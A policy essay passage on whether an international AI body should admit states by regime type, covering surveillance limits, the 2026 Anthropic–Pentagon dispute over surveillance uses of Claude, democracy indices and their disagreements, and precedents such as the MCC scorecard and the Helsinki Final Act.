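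Openness usually makes verification easier. A state with a free press and privately owned sites has fewer secrets for inspectors to find by accident, and outsiders already know much about it. Where the government controls the press and the military owns the sites, inspectors may discover corruption or disloyalty as well as weapons. This is probably the best argument for a link between regime type and verification, and it depends on what the government wants to hide, whether or not any insider would speak. Agreement with a closed state is still possible. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in 1986, while it was still a one-party state.

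For AI verification, the location of the chips may matter as much as the political system. Companies own most of the large data centres in the United States, but if they also run military work there, a foreign inspector becomes a security risk. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. They also describe hardware that would let a state prove what its chips are doing without disclosing exactly where they are. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If these tools work, they would reduce the risks of inspection most for the states with the most secrets.

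Openness can also make the bargaining harder. Chinese officials can learn about American AI from newspapers, court cases and congressional hearings, whereas American officials have fewer such sources in China. The United States would therefore need to learn more from inspections than China would. If each side got the same number of visits, the United States would still know less about China than China knew about the United States. But if the United States got more, China would have to accept a visibly unequal arrangement.

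## Defining a limit on AI-enabled mass surveillance

Amodei and other supporters of political criteria want to restrict governments' surveillance systems. A limit on surveillance is a conduct test, so a treaty could apply it equally to China, France and the United States. But the drafters would have to define the surveillance they want to stop, and someone would have to be able to check for it. Few governments, democratic or not, would want foreign inspectors to look at their surveillance systems.

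### Who is scanned and who is sought

It makes more sense to define mass surveillance by how many people are scanned than by how many are sought. Under this definition, it means examining data about large numbers of people whom nobody has a particular reason to suspect. For example, police who run face recognition on street cameras examine everyone who walks past, even when they want only one person. Officials can call this "targeted" because they know whom they are looking for, just as they can with a phone tap, which picks up only the suspect and whoever is on the other end. A definition based on the number of people sought would therefore miss most of what worries critics.

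Suppose a camera network scans 10 million people for 100 suspects, and the software wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of innocent people to someone on the list. Each full pass produces

false alerts = (10,000,000 − 100) × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Even if the system finds all 100 suspects, only about 1 per cent of its alerts are correct. Running it once a day would give the police about 70,000 false alerts a week.

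The error rate also needs a definition. The 0.1 per cent could be the chance of a false match each time the software compares one face with one photograph. Since each passer-by goes through 100 comparisons, the chance of at least one false match would then be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent, and a full pass would produce some 950,000 false alerts.

Good systems now do much better than this. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. That rate would produce about 30 false alerts in the example. But accuracy, which ITU standards can specify, doesn't determine whether surveillance is mass surveillance. A system that made no errors would still examine 100,000 people for every suspect, and if it stored the results, the government would know where everyone had been. A limit on errors would protect people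 from wrongful arrest, but it wouldn't stop a government from tracking its critics.

If the police tapped the phones of the same 100 suspects, and each suspect talked to 50 other people, the police would listen to 5,000 others, or 50 per suspect. The drafters would have to set the limit somewhere between 50 and 100,000. They could exempt border gates that compare a traveller's face with her own passport, since these don't search for anyone. A harder case is when police compare one suspect's photograph with 10 million driving licences. The software examines 10 million faces even though nobody has filmed a crowd, and governments that allow such searches would probably ask for an exception.

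### What existing texts restrict

| Text | What it restricts | Main exceptions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 17 | "Arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy | Interference that is lawful and not arbitrary | Binds its parties; China has signed but not ratified |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | Using AI for mass surveillance | None | Not binding |
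| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Live face recognition and similar methods, used by police in public places | Three kinds of police search; national security | Binds EU states |
| Council of Europe AI convention | AI activities that violate privacy and other human rights | National security; national defence | Binds its parties once in force |

None of the four sets a maximum number of people.

The UN committee that oversees the covenant said in 1988 that interference permitted by law can still be arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. So a government can't satisfy Article 17 just by legalising whatever it does. But honest lawyers could disagree about whether a city's camera network is reasonable, and inspectors would need a more exact standard.

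UNESCO's Recommendation says most plainly that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". UNESCO's members adopted it by acclamation in November 2021, with China's support. The United States had left the organisation and took no part. Supporting the text committed China to very little, because it doesn't define mass surveillance and any government can call its own system something else. A negotiator can still use the sentence, since China can't easily dismiss the whole subject as a Western invention after endorsing it.

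The EU Act is much more precise. Police may use live face recognition in public only to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Article 5 also bans building face databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras.

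The exceptions still depend on whom the police are looking for. Police looking for one kidnapper may scan everyone in a railway station if an authority agrees that the scan is necessary and limits its time and place. A scan of 10 million people would probably fail that test, but the Act doesn't set a numerical limit. Police who record the video and search it later fall outside this ban and face lighter rules.

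The exemption for national security is a bigger gap. The EU Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence and doesn't require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. If a global treaty copied either exclusion, China could exempt its surveillance in Xinjiang from the limit, because Beijing describes its policy there as counter-terrorism. European governments that kept the exclusion for their own intelligence services would find it awkward to refuse it to other countries.

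### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fell out over whether Claude, the company's AI model, could be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department had always prohibited both uses. In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal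 agency to stop using Anthropic's products, while Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk.

Both sides claimed to oppose mass surveillance. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Amodei argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that some mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the dispute might depend on what each side meant by "surveillance".

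Accounts of the last day of talks support that suggestion. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* summarises reports by the New York Times and the Atlantic. According to the Times, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data such as locations and browsing histories. The Atlantic also listed credit card transactions and questions people had typed into chatbots. If these reports are accurate, the department could sincerely call mass surveillance illegal and still want to analyse Americans' data in bulk, because American law treats buying a record very differently from seizing it.

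### The data-broker gap

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records from the phone company. A 1986 law also limits when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government, but it restricts sales to private buyers much less. Apps also collect location data and sell it to data brokers, which trade in personal information. A broker can then sell a government agency data that the agency would have needed a warrant to demand.

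In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it bought phone location data, some of it about Americans, and didn't think *Carpenter* required a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill against such purchases in April 2024, but it didn't become law. Amodei wants this legal gap closed and acknowledges that it is older than AI.

AI makes the gap more important because it makes the data easier to use. Amodei pointed out in his February statement that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Private companies have already collected these records, so a treaty has to limit analysis as well as what governments collect.

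Small differences in wording affect how much surveillance OpenAI's contract with the department allows. They agreed to it on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Axios, the first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information" but still allowed the use of data bought from brokers. Three days later, OpenAI and the department added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new clauses, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published, also prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with commercially acquired data.

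Critics thought the new wording was still too loose. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected to "deliberate" because agencies often rely on data they buy or collect incidentally. Tech Policy Press's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asked what the clause would mean for Americans whose data are incidentally included in a large dataset. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could also imply watching someone over time, so a single query about who attended a protest might fall outside the ban.

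A treaty limit on "intentional" surveillance would give every member the latitude that US agencies have under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under that section, the National Security Agency may not intentionally target Americans, but it can keep messages that Americans exchange with foreigners it does target. The FBI searched this material for information about Americans up to 3.4 million times in 2021, and more than half of those searches were related to one hacking investigation. It is also easier to count the people scanned than to prove what an agency intended.

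The word "lawful" causes a different problem, because a government can change its own laws. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims to solve this by tying the contract to surveillance law as it stands today. That might work for one country, but in a treaty it would fix a different limit for each member, with the loosest limits for states whose laws already permit the most surveillance.

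### What the dispute implies for a treaty

The two companies also differed in whether they could check how the department used their models. Anthropic's limit was purely contractual. The company could neither enforce it technically nor see the department's prompts, and it had no access to the risk score that the government version of Claude recorded for each prompt. OpenAI provides its model only through the cloud and runs its own classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. It says this will let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines, but the claim deserves some caution because OpenAI wants to reassure its customers and has published only parts of the contract. Still, a company can at least see the requests when it runs the server, which it can't do when it hands over a copy of the model. Developers of open-weight models, including Chinese ones, can't see the requests either.

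The courts have not settled what mass surveillance means, because the lawsuits are about procurement, free speech and fair procedure. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

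The two courts applied different statutes. The one in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the one in the Washington case covers "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case on 13 October, and Morse thinks the court probably will (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

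A government that treated an American company this way might still accept a surveillance limit from foreign inspectors if it had negotiated the limit itself. Hegseth said he objected to a supplier holding a veto over the military, and within days his department accepted a written limit from OpenAI. But both companies' limits protect only Americans, and Amodei's statement supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. No major power is likely to give up spying abroad, so a realistic treaty would protect people from surveillance by the government of the country they are in.

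### A limit in five parts

The following draft applies to everyone on a state's territory and to all its agencies, including the intelligence services. It covers data the state has bought as well as data it has collected. Each face or personal record that the software examines counts as one scan. The figures are only illustrative.

1. Before a search begins, an official outside the agency running it signs an order that names the people sought, the place and an end date no more than 30 days away.
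2. One order covers at most 1 million scans, and a year's scans add up to no more than a tenth of the country's population.
3. The agency deletes data about people who don't match within 24 hours.
4. The agency doesn't join two databases unless the order names both.
5. The system logs every search under its order number, and inspectors can read the log.

| Part | How inspectors could check it | How a government could evade it |
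|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Compare the dates of orders and searches | Appoint officials who sign everything |
| Number scanned | Add up the scans in the logs | Run a second, undeclared system |
| Retention | Look for old records in the declared system | Copy the data elsewhere first |
| Joining of databases | Examine the connections and the searches | Let a contractor or a friendly state do it |
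| Logs | Sample entries and run test searches | Keep some searches out of the log |

The draft's rule on authorisation is less strict than European law. In 2021, in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but it faulted Britain for letting a minister approve the warrants instead of requiring approval from someone independent of the government. A one-party state couldn't meet that requirement, so the draft uses a weaker rule, even though it allows officials who approve every request. Even a court may refuse very few requests. The American court that handles foreign intelligence warrants rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although it made the government change others. An order may be useful mainly because it gives inspectors a document to compare with the log.

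If the limit were a tenth of the population, a country of 70 million people could make 7 million scans a year, enough for the Metropolitan Police's three million. A country of 1.4 billion could make 140 million, which the network in the example would use up in 14 days. The draft counts scans rather than different people because counting people would require the system to recognise and remember each of them, which the limit is supposed to prevent. One search of 10 million driving licences would exceed the limit for a single order, so the drafters might need a separate allowance for stored photographs.

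The retention rule is practical. When a British court examined South Wales Police's use of live face recognition in 2020, the force was already almost immediately deleting the data of people who didn't match. Proving that nobody kept a copy is harder, because the data is so small. The numbers that software uses to represent a face take up about 2 kilobytes, so 10 million faces need 20 gigabytes, which fit on a cheap memory stick. Recording that many faces every day for a year would fill no more than one large hard disk.

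Joining databases can turn ordinary records into a means of control. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app used by police in Xinjiang and found that it drew on a system that combined many kinds of personal data and flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity. There are related worries in democracies. Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, reports experts' warnings about AI combined with the Trump administration's sweeping collection of personal data. The rule has to cover "anonymous" data too, because removing names isn't enough. A 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

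Logs are the easiest part to audit. If 1 per cent of the logged searches had no valid order, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. Inspectors could also put a volunteer's photograph on the watchlist, send the volunteer past a camera and see whether the alert appears in the log. Neither check would reveal a second system connected to the same cameras.

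Chip counts and power meters could help to verify limits on AI training, but they are of little use for verifying a limit on surveillance. Comparing one face with 10 million stored ones takes roughly 10 billion calculations, which a laptop can do in about a second. Analysing live video from thousands of cameras takes much more equipment. Outsiders can sometimes learn about that equipment from police tenders, but a government can stop publishing them.

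A cooperative government could therefore show that its declared systems comply with the limit, but it couldn't prove that it had no undeclared ones. Intelligence agencies would be the hardest to check. The limit is therefore better suited to police cameras, and to any equipment an AI body supplies, than to all of a state's surveillance. Making it a condition of entry to the body would favour states that are good at hiding their systems over states that declare them.

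### How a surveillance test would sort states

Many democracies use these systems too. In September 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment published an index of AI surveillance covering 176 countries. He found that at least 75 used face recognition, "smart" policing or city-wide camera platforms. They included 51 per cent of advanced democracies, 37 per cent of closed autocracies and 41 per cent of each of the two groups in between. In a 2022 update, 97 of 179 countries used AI surveillance and 78 used face recognition, up from 64. The update also included social media surveillance, so the totals of 75 and 97 aren't strictly comparable.

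The index behind these figures records whether a state has the technology, and Feldstein didn't try to separate lawful uses from abuses, so the figures don't show that democracies watch their people more closely than dictatorships do. Rich countries can afford more surveillance technology, and journalists in open countries are more likely to report it. The economists who studied Chinese police purchases later found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import Chinese face recognition, particularly in years of unrest. Regime type may therefore be a better guide to why a government buys the cameras than to whether it has them.

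A ban on owning such systems would have excluded about half of the advanced democracies in 2019 and admitted most of the closed autocracies. The five-part limit would be fairer because it depends on how a state uses the technology. Britain's police might pass it, but its intelligence services might not. A poor dictatorship could pass because it had no cameras. East Germany would also have passed, because its secret police relied on more than 170,000 informants.

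## Measuring regime type for an admission decision

A democracy test would have kept East Germany out, because its ruling party arranged election results in advance. Few applicants to an international AI body would be as easy to judge. If the founders made democracy a condition of entry, they could let members vote on each applicant, as the EU does, or rely on a published index. An index would make it harder for members to favour friendly states. But the founders would have to choose one, and the three best-known indices disagree about India, Indonesia, Singapore, Hungary and Kenya.

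### V-Dem's scores and regime types

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks academics and other country experts detailed questions, such as how free the last election was. They answer most questions on a scale from 0 to 4. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that V-Dem has more than 4,200 experts and that 61 per cent of them were born or live in the main country they assess.

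V-Dem then adjusts statistically for differences between experts, because one expert's 3 may mean the same as another's 2. Many experts also rate other countries, or short descriptions of imaginary ones, which lets V-Dem estimate how strict and reliable each expert is. Its model then combines the answers into one estimate with a margin of uncertainty, which is wider where experts disagree or where V-Dem has few of them.

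V-Dem combines these estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has five components: whether voters choose the officials who hold power (E), how many adults may vote (V), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (X). The score is the average of a weighted mean and a product:

EDI = ½(0.125E + 0.125V + 0.25C + 0.25A + 0.25X) + ½(E × V × C × A × X)

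Suppose a state scores 1 for elected officials and 1 for suffrage, but 0.6 on each of the other three components. The weighted mean is 0.70 and the product is about 0.22. The EDI is the average of the two, 0.46, whereas a plain average of the five scores would be 0.76. V-Dem includes the product because an honest vote count does little to make a state democratic if the opposition can't campaign.

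Finally, a rule that Anna Lührmann, Marcus Tannenberg and Staffan Lindberg published in 2018 sorts states into four types.

| Type | Main requirements | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty election for the chief executive or the legislature | 35 |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness to count as a democracy | 57 |
| Electoral democracy | EDI above 0.5, with multiparty elections that are reasonably free and fair | 56 |
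| Liberal democracy | Also above 0.8 for checks on the executive and civil liberties, with transparent laws and access to courts | 31 |

Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) describes an electoral autocracy as a regime whose citizens can vote in multiparty elections but lack some of the freedoms that make those elections meaningful.

Under V-Dem's classification, the United States was an electoral democracy in 2025, having lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for checks on the executive and civil liberties was 0.75. Britain and Canada scored well above 0.8 but are also classified as electoral democracies, because the rule has further requirements about laws and courts. An AI body that admitted only V-Dem's liberal democracies would therefore exclude all three.

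Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise this use of categories in a commentary printed with the report. They call the breakpoints arbitrary because states within a group may be quite different, and some may closely resemble states in another group. V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not the rule that sorts states into four types.

### Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit

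Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, uses a simpler method. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores 195 countries and 13 territories on ten questions about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties. Each question is worth up to 4 points, so the maximum is 100. The two totals count equally in deciding whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free, so one point for political rights is worth as much as one and a half for civil liberties.

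Outside analysts propose the scores and expert advisers review them, but Freedom House's own staff are responsible for the final decisions. Freedom House publishes no margin of error. It also keeps a separate list of electoral democracies. That list has 106 countries for 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders, compared with V-Dem's total of 87. Part of the difference comes from small states that V-Dem doesn't cover.

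The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) rates democracy using 60 questions, most of which its analysts answer with 0, 0.5 or 1. The questions fall into five categories, each scored out of ten, and a country's overall score is the average of the five. EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) gave India an overall score of 7.29, based on 8.67 for elections and pluralism, 7.50 for the functioning of government, 7.22 for political participation, 6.88 for political culture and 6.18 for civil liberties.

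According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026), the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) classifies countries scoring above 8 as full democracies, those from 6 to 8 as flawed democracies, those from 4 to 6 as hybrid regimes, and the rest as authoritarian. Because the score includes participation and political culture, low turnout or public sympathy for strong leaders can lower it even if a country's institutions haven't changed. The EIU doesn't name its experts or publish a margin of error.

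### Ten states that an AI body might consider

The V-Dem column gives the EDI, with its standard deviation in brackets. All three sets of results describe 2025.

| State | V-Dem | Freedom House | EIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.74 (0.052), electoral democracy | 81, Free | 7.65, flawed democracy |
| Brazil | 0.78 (0.054), electoral democracy | 73, Free | Flawed democracy |
| Kenya | 0.56 (0.062), electoral democracy | Partly Free | Hybrid regime |
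| Indonesia | 0.46 (0.059), electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Singapore | 0.43 (0.051), electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Hungary | 0.42 (0.052), electoral autocracy | 65, Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| India | 0.38 (0.046), electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free | 6.96, flawed democracy |
| Russia | 0.17 (0.013), electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free | Authoritarian |
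| United Arab Emirates | 0.10 (0.017), closed autocracy | Not Free | Authoritarian |
| China | 0.07 (0.004), closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | Authoritarian |

The EIU score for the United States comes from Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump’s Inauguration*. India's is its 2024 score minus the 0.33-point fall reported in EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026). The EIU categories for Brazil, Hungary, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and China are based on their 2024 scores, because none of these countries was among those whose scores changed most in 2025, and a smaller change would not have altered their categories. *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (Sinaking, 2026) lists Indonesia 60th and Singapore 68th, both above Paraguay, which the EIU classes as a flawed democracy.

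Any of the indices could be used to exclude China, Russia and the Emirates, but the choice of index matters for Kenya and Singapore. A body that required at least an electoral democracy in V-Dem's sense would admit Kenya and refuse Singapore. One that required at least a flawed democracy in the EIU's sense would admit Singapore and refuse Kenya, and one that admitted only countries Freedom House rates Free would refuse both.

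### Why the indices disagree about India

According to V-Dem, as quoted by The Wire, India entered the uncertain range just above the line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy in 2015, fell just below it in 2017 and was clearly an electoral autocracy by 2019. Freedom House lowered India from Free to Partly Free in 2020. The EIU still rates India a flawed democracy, like the United States, although India's score had one of the largest falls of 2025.

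Random error in V-Dem's estimate doesn't explain the disagreement. India's EDI is more than two and a half standard deviations below 0.5, so by V-Dem's own figures the chance that its true score is above 0.5 is less than 1 per cent.

The formulas explain part of the difference. The EIU averages its scores, so India's high marks for elections make up for its lower mark for civil liberties. V-Dem multiplies its scores, so a country gets much less credit for elections when the press and the opposition are under pressure. The two formulas reflect different views of what democracy requires, and the founders of an AI body would have to choose between those views when they chose an index.

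Indian critics also question who does the scoring. Open's *Assembly Elections 2026* calls V-Dem's label a mischaracterisation by political scientists who live and work in the West. In 2022 Sanjeev Sanyal, an economic adviser to the Indian prime minister, and Aakanksha Arora objected that the indices depend on a small number of unknown experts. They pointed out that India's recent scores were about as low as during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government jailed opposition leaders and censored newspapers. That comparison is a fair reason to examine the scores closely. V-Dem can answer that many of its experts live in the countries they rate, and that it withholds their names partly to protect those under repressive governments. But if a government were refused entry because of these scores, it would have no way to question the experts who gave them.

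*The Global State of Democracy 2025* (2025), by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, presents close results better by giving a range of possible ranks alongside each rank. For representation, which covers elections and parties, it ranks Indonesia 72nd, with a range of 63rd to 80th, and India 73rd, with a range of 65th to 80th. These ranges overlap too much to justify admitting one country and refusing the other.

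### Scores close to the threshold

Suppose an AI body admits states that score at least 0.50, and an applicant scores 0.52 with a standard error of 0.04. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that its true value is below the line is

P(true value < 0.50) = Φ((0.50 − 0.52) / 0.04) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. The body would admit this state with about a 31 per cent chance that it doesn't meet the condition.

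If the founders wanted to be 95 per cent sure, they would have to require a score of about 0.57 from any state with the same standard error. That would keep out more autocracies, but it would also refuse, about two times in three, a state whose true value was 0.55.

In V-Dem's data, Malaysia and Bosnia and Herzegovina both have an EDI of 0.50 after rounding, with the same standard deviation, but Malaysia is on the democratic side of the line and Bosnia is not. V-Dem places such states in a "grey zone", which contains 13 states just above the line and 8 just below it. The zone extends roughly one standard deviation from the line in most cases, so it leaves out some doubtful ones. By the same calculation, Kenya has about a 17 per cent chance of belonging below the line, and Indonesia has about a 25 per cent chance of belonging above it.

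Scores for past years can change too. Every year, V-Dem adds experts and recalculates its whole dataset, including the years it has already published. A state could join based on its 2025 score and learn a year later that its revised score for 2025 was below the admission threshold.

The indices also lag behind events. The editions published in spring 2026 describe 2025, so they don't reflect Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026. The latest edition might still describe an overthrown government more than a year after a coup. The body could reduce these problems by averaging several years or by requiring countries to pass on two of three indices, but averaging would make the body even slower to notice a coup.

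### Applying the cut-offs to WAICO

Accounts of the signings name 20 of WAICO's 38 founding members. The table applies four possible cut-offs to these 20.

| Cut-off | Founders with a score | Founders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem: electoral or liberal democracy | 18 | 1 (Brazil) |
| Freedom House: Free | 20 | 2 (Brazil, Dominica) |
| Freedom House: Free or Partly Free | 20 | 7 (also Georgia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia, Togo) |
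| EIU: full or flawed democracy | 18 | 2 or 3 (Brazil, Indonesia and perhaps Serbia) |

Serbia's classification is uncertain because it scored 6.26 in 2024, and a modest fall to 6 would make the country a hybrid regime. V-Dem and the EIU don't cover Brunei or Dominica. Dominica, one of the freest of the 20, would have no score to submit to an AI body that relied on either index.

The totals for all 38 could be higher, because AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) doesn't name the ten African signatories, and some African states are democracies by all three measures. A strict cut-off would still exclude most of WAICO's best-known members. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off, since accepting Freedom House's Partly Free countries would more than triple the number of identified founders that pass.

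### Have the experts become more pessimistic?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng asked whether the world's recent decline in democracy was partly a product of how researchers measure it. Instead of expert opinions, they used indicators that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail or kill. On average, these indicators showed little decline over the previous decade.

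Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic as they read more about democratic backsliding, and so might give a country a lower mark than before for the same conduct. They didn't deny that democracy had declined in particular countries. They also considered another explanation, that leaders had learned to weaken democracy in ways that Little and Meng's indicators miss.

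Carl Henrik Knutsen and other members of the V-Dem project replied that supposedly objective indicators also involve judgement and cover only part of democracy. A government can bring a newspaper into line by having a friendly businessman buy it, without jailing anyone. They also found little evidence in V-Dem's data that experts had become systematically harsher.

The 2026 commentary by the four principal investigators, including Knutsen, makes the two sides look closer. Where elections are still held, their average quality worldwide has hardly changed in a decade, which agrees with Little and Meng's findings. Freedom of expression and association, which are harder to count, have declined, and more recently coups have reduced the number of countries with elected leaders. According to the commentary, the liberal democracy scores of 175 of 179 countries did not change by a statistically significant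 amount from 2024 to 2025.

Even a small change in experts' standards could affect which states qualify for admission. If V-Dem's experts scored every country 0.05 lower on the EDI, Nigeria, Malaysia, Honduras, Fiji, Guyana and Mongolia would all fall below 0.5 and lose their place without having changed anything.

### The 2021 Summit for Democracy

In December 2021 President Joe Biden invited about 110 governments to a video conference on defending democracy. His administration published no scores or criteria for choosing them and said that an invitation was not a mark of approval.

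By Freedom House's ratings at the time, most of the guests were Free, but about thirty were Partly Free and three were Not Free: Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Congo, with 20 points out of 100, and India, with 67, were invited, but Hungary, with 69, was not, so no cut-off on that index could have produced this list. The administration may have had reasons to encourage Congo and put pressure on Hungary, but nobody outside it could check them against a rule.

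Invitations to the 2021 Summit for Democracy carried no voting rights or funding, but the choice of whom to invite still caused trouble. Hungary, which was not invited, blocked a joint EU contribution, and Pakistan was invited but stayed away. Governments would have much more reason to contest a list that decided who could vote on rules for AI.

### What happens when money depends on a score

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency that Congress created in 2004, uses a formal rule to help decide which poorer countries receive its large grants. Under the scorecard it introduced for fiscal year 2012, a country had to pass at least half of 20 indicators, including control of corruption and either political rights or civil liberties. MCC used Freedom House's scores for these last two. To pass, a country needed more than 17 points out of 40 for political rights or more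 than 25 out of 60 for civil liberties.

MCC's board makes the final choice, and it has departed from the scores. In 2004 it selected Georgia despite a failing mark on corruption, because a new government had just promised reform. In 2006 it selected Jordan, a monarchy and American ally that did poorly on political rights, and in 2010 MCC signed a $275 million grant agreement with Jordan. Discretion also lets MCC act quickly. After a coup in Madagascar in 2009, it ended its programme there within months, without waiting for the next edition of an index. An AI body would probably want the same power, but it could ask its board to publish its reasons whenever it overrode a score.

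Some governments set up committees to improve their MCC marks. The agency wants them to do this through reform, but a government can also try to change the measurement. MCC took several of its economic indicators from the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2021 investigators hired by the bank found that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the bank's leaders, which raised China from 85th place to 78th. The bank was then seeking China's support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the leaders the investigators criticised, denied wrongdoing. The bank stopped publishing the report. An AI body whose own staff scored its members would be open to the same kind of pressure from China or the United States.

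Using an outside index moves the problem to whoever pays for the index. V-Dem gets much of its money from European public research funders. The EIU sells country analysis to businesses and governments, including some governments that it scores. Freedom House has long received most of its income from US government grants, but it says private donations paid for all of its 2026 report. That report also lowered the United States' score by three points, which doesn't suggest favouritism towards Washington.

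For an AI body, company funding of an index could be a more serious concern than government funding. The online acknowledgements for Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* include Google and Meta, which both develop frontier AI. The donor list in the printed summary includes neither, so the web page may be out of date. Before relying on the scores, the body would need to find out whether companies it is meant to regulate help pay for them.

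## What the Helsinki Final Act shows about linking security and rights

Founders who don't trust democracy scores could admit every state, have all of them promise to respect human rights, and argue about compliance afterwards. Thirty-five governments, those of the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania, did this in Helsinki on 1 August 1975, when they signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The Act combined military and human rights commitments, which is a form of linkage, or making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another.

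Diplomats called the Final Act's three main groups of commitments "baskets". According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the first covered security, the second covered economics, science and the environment, and the third covered humanitarian and other cooperation. The third basket included practical matters such as reuniting families divided by the Iron Curtain. The Final Act was a political promise and was not legally binding.

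The security basket begins with ten principles, two of which are hard to reconcile. Under Principle VI, states refrain from intervening in one another's internal affairs. Under Principle VII, they respect human rights and confirm "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". A government could therefore answer a complaint about political prisoners by citing Principle VI. The *Final Act* (CSCE, 1975) does not settle which principle should prevail. It requires states to apply all ten equally and to interpret each in the light of the others. In a review of the book *The Helsinki Effect*, LeBlanc (2002) recalls that most people expected non-intervention to prevail.

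### Dictatorships signed as equals

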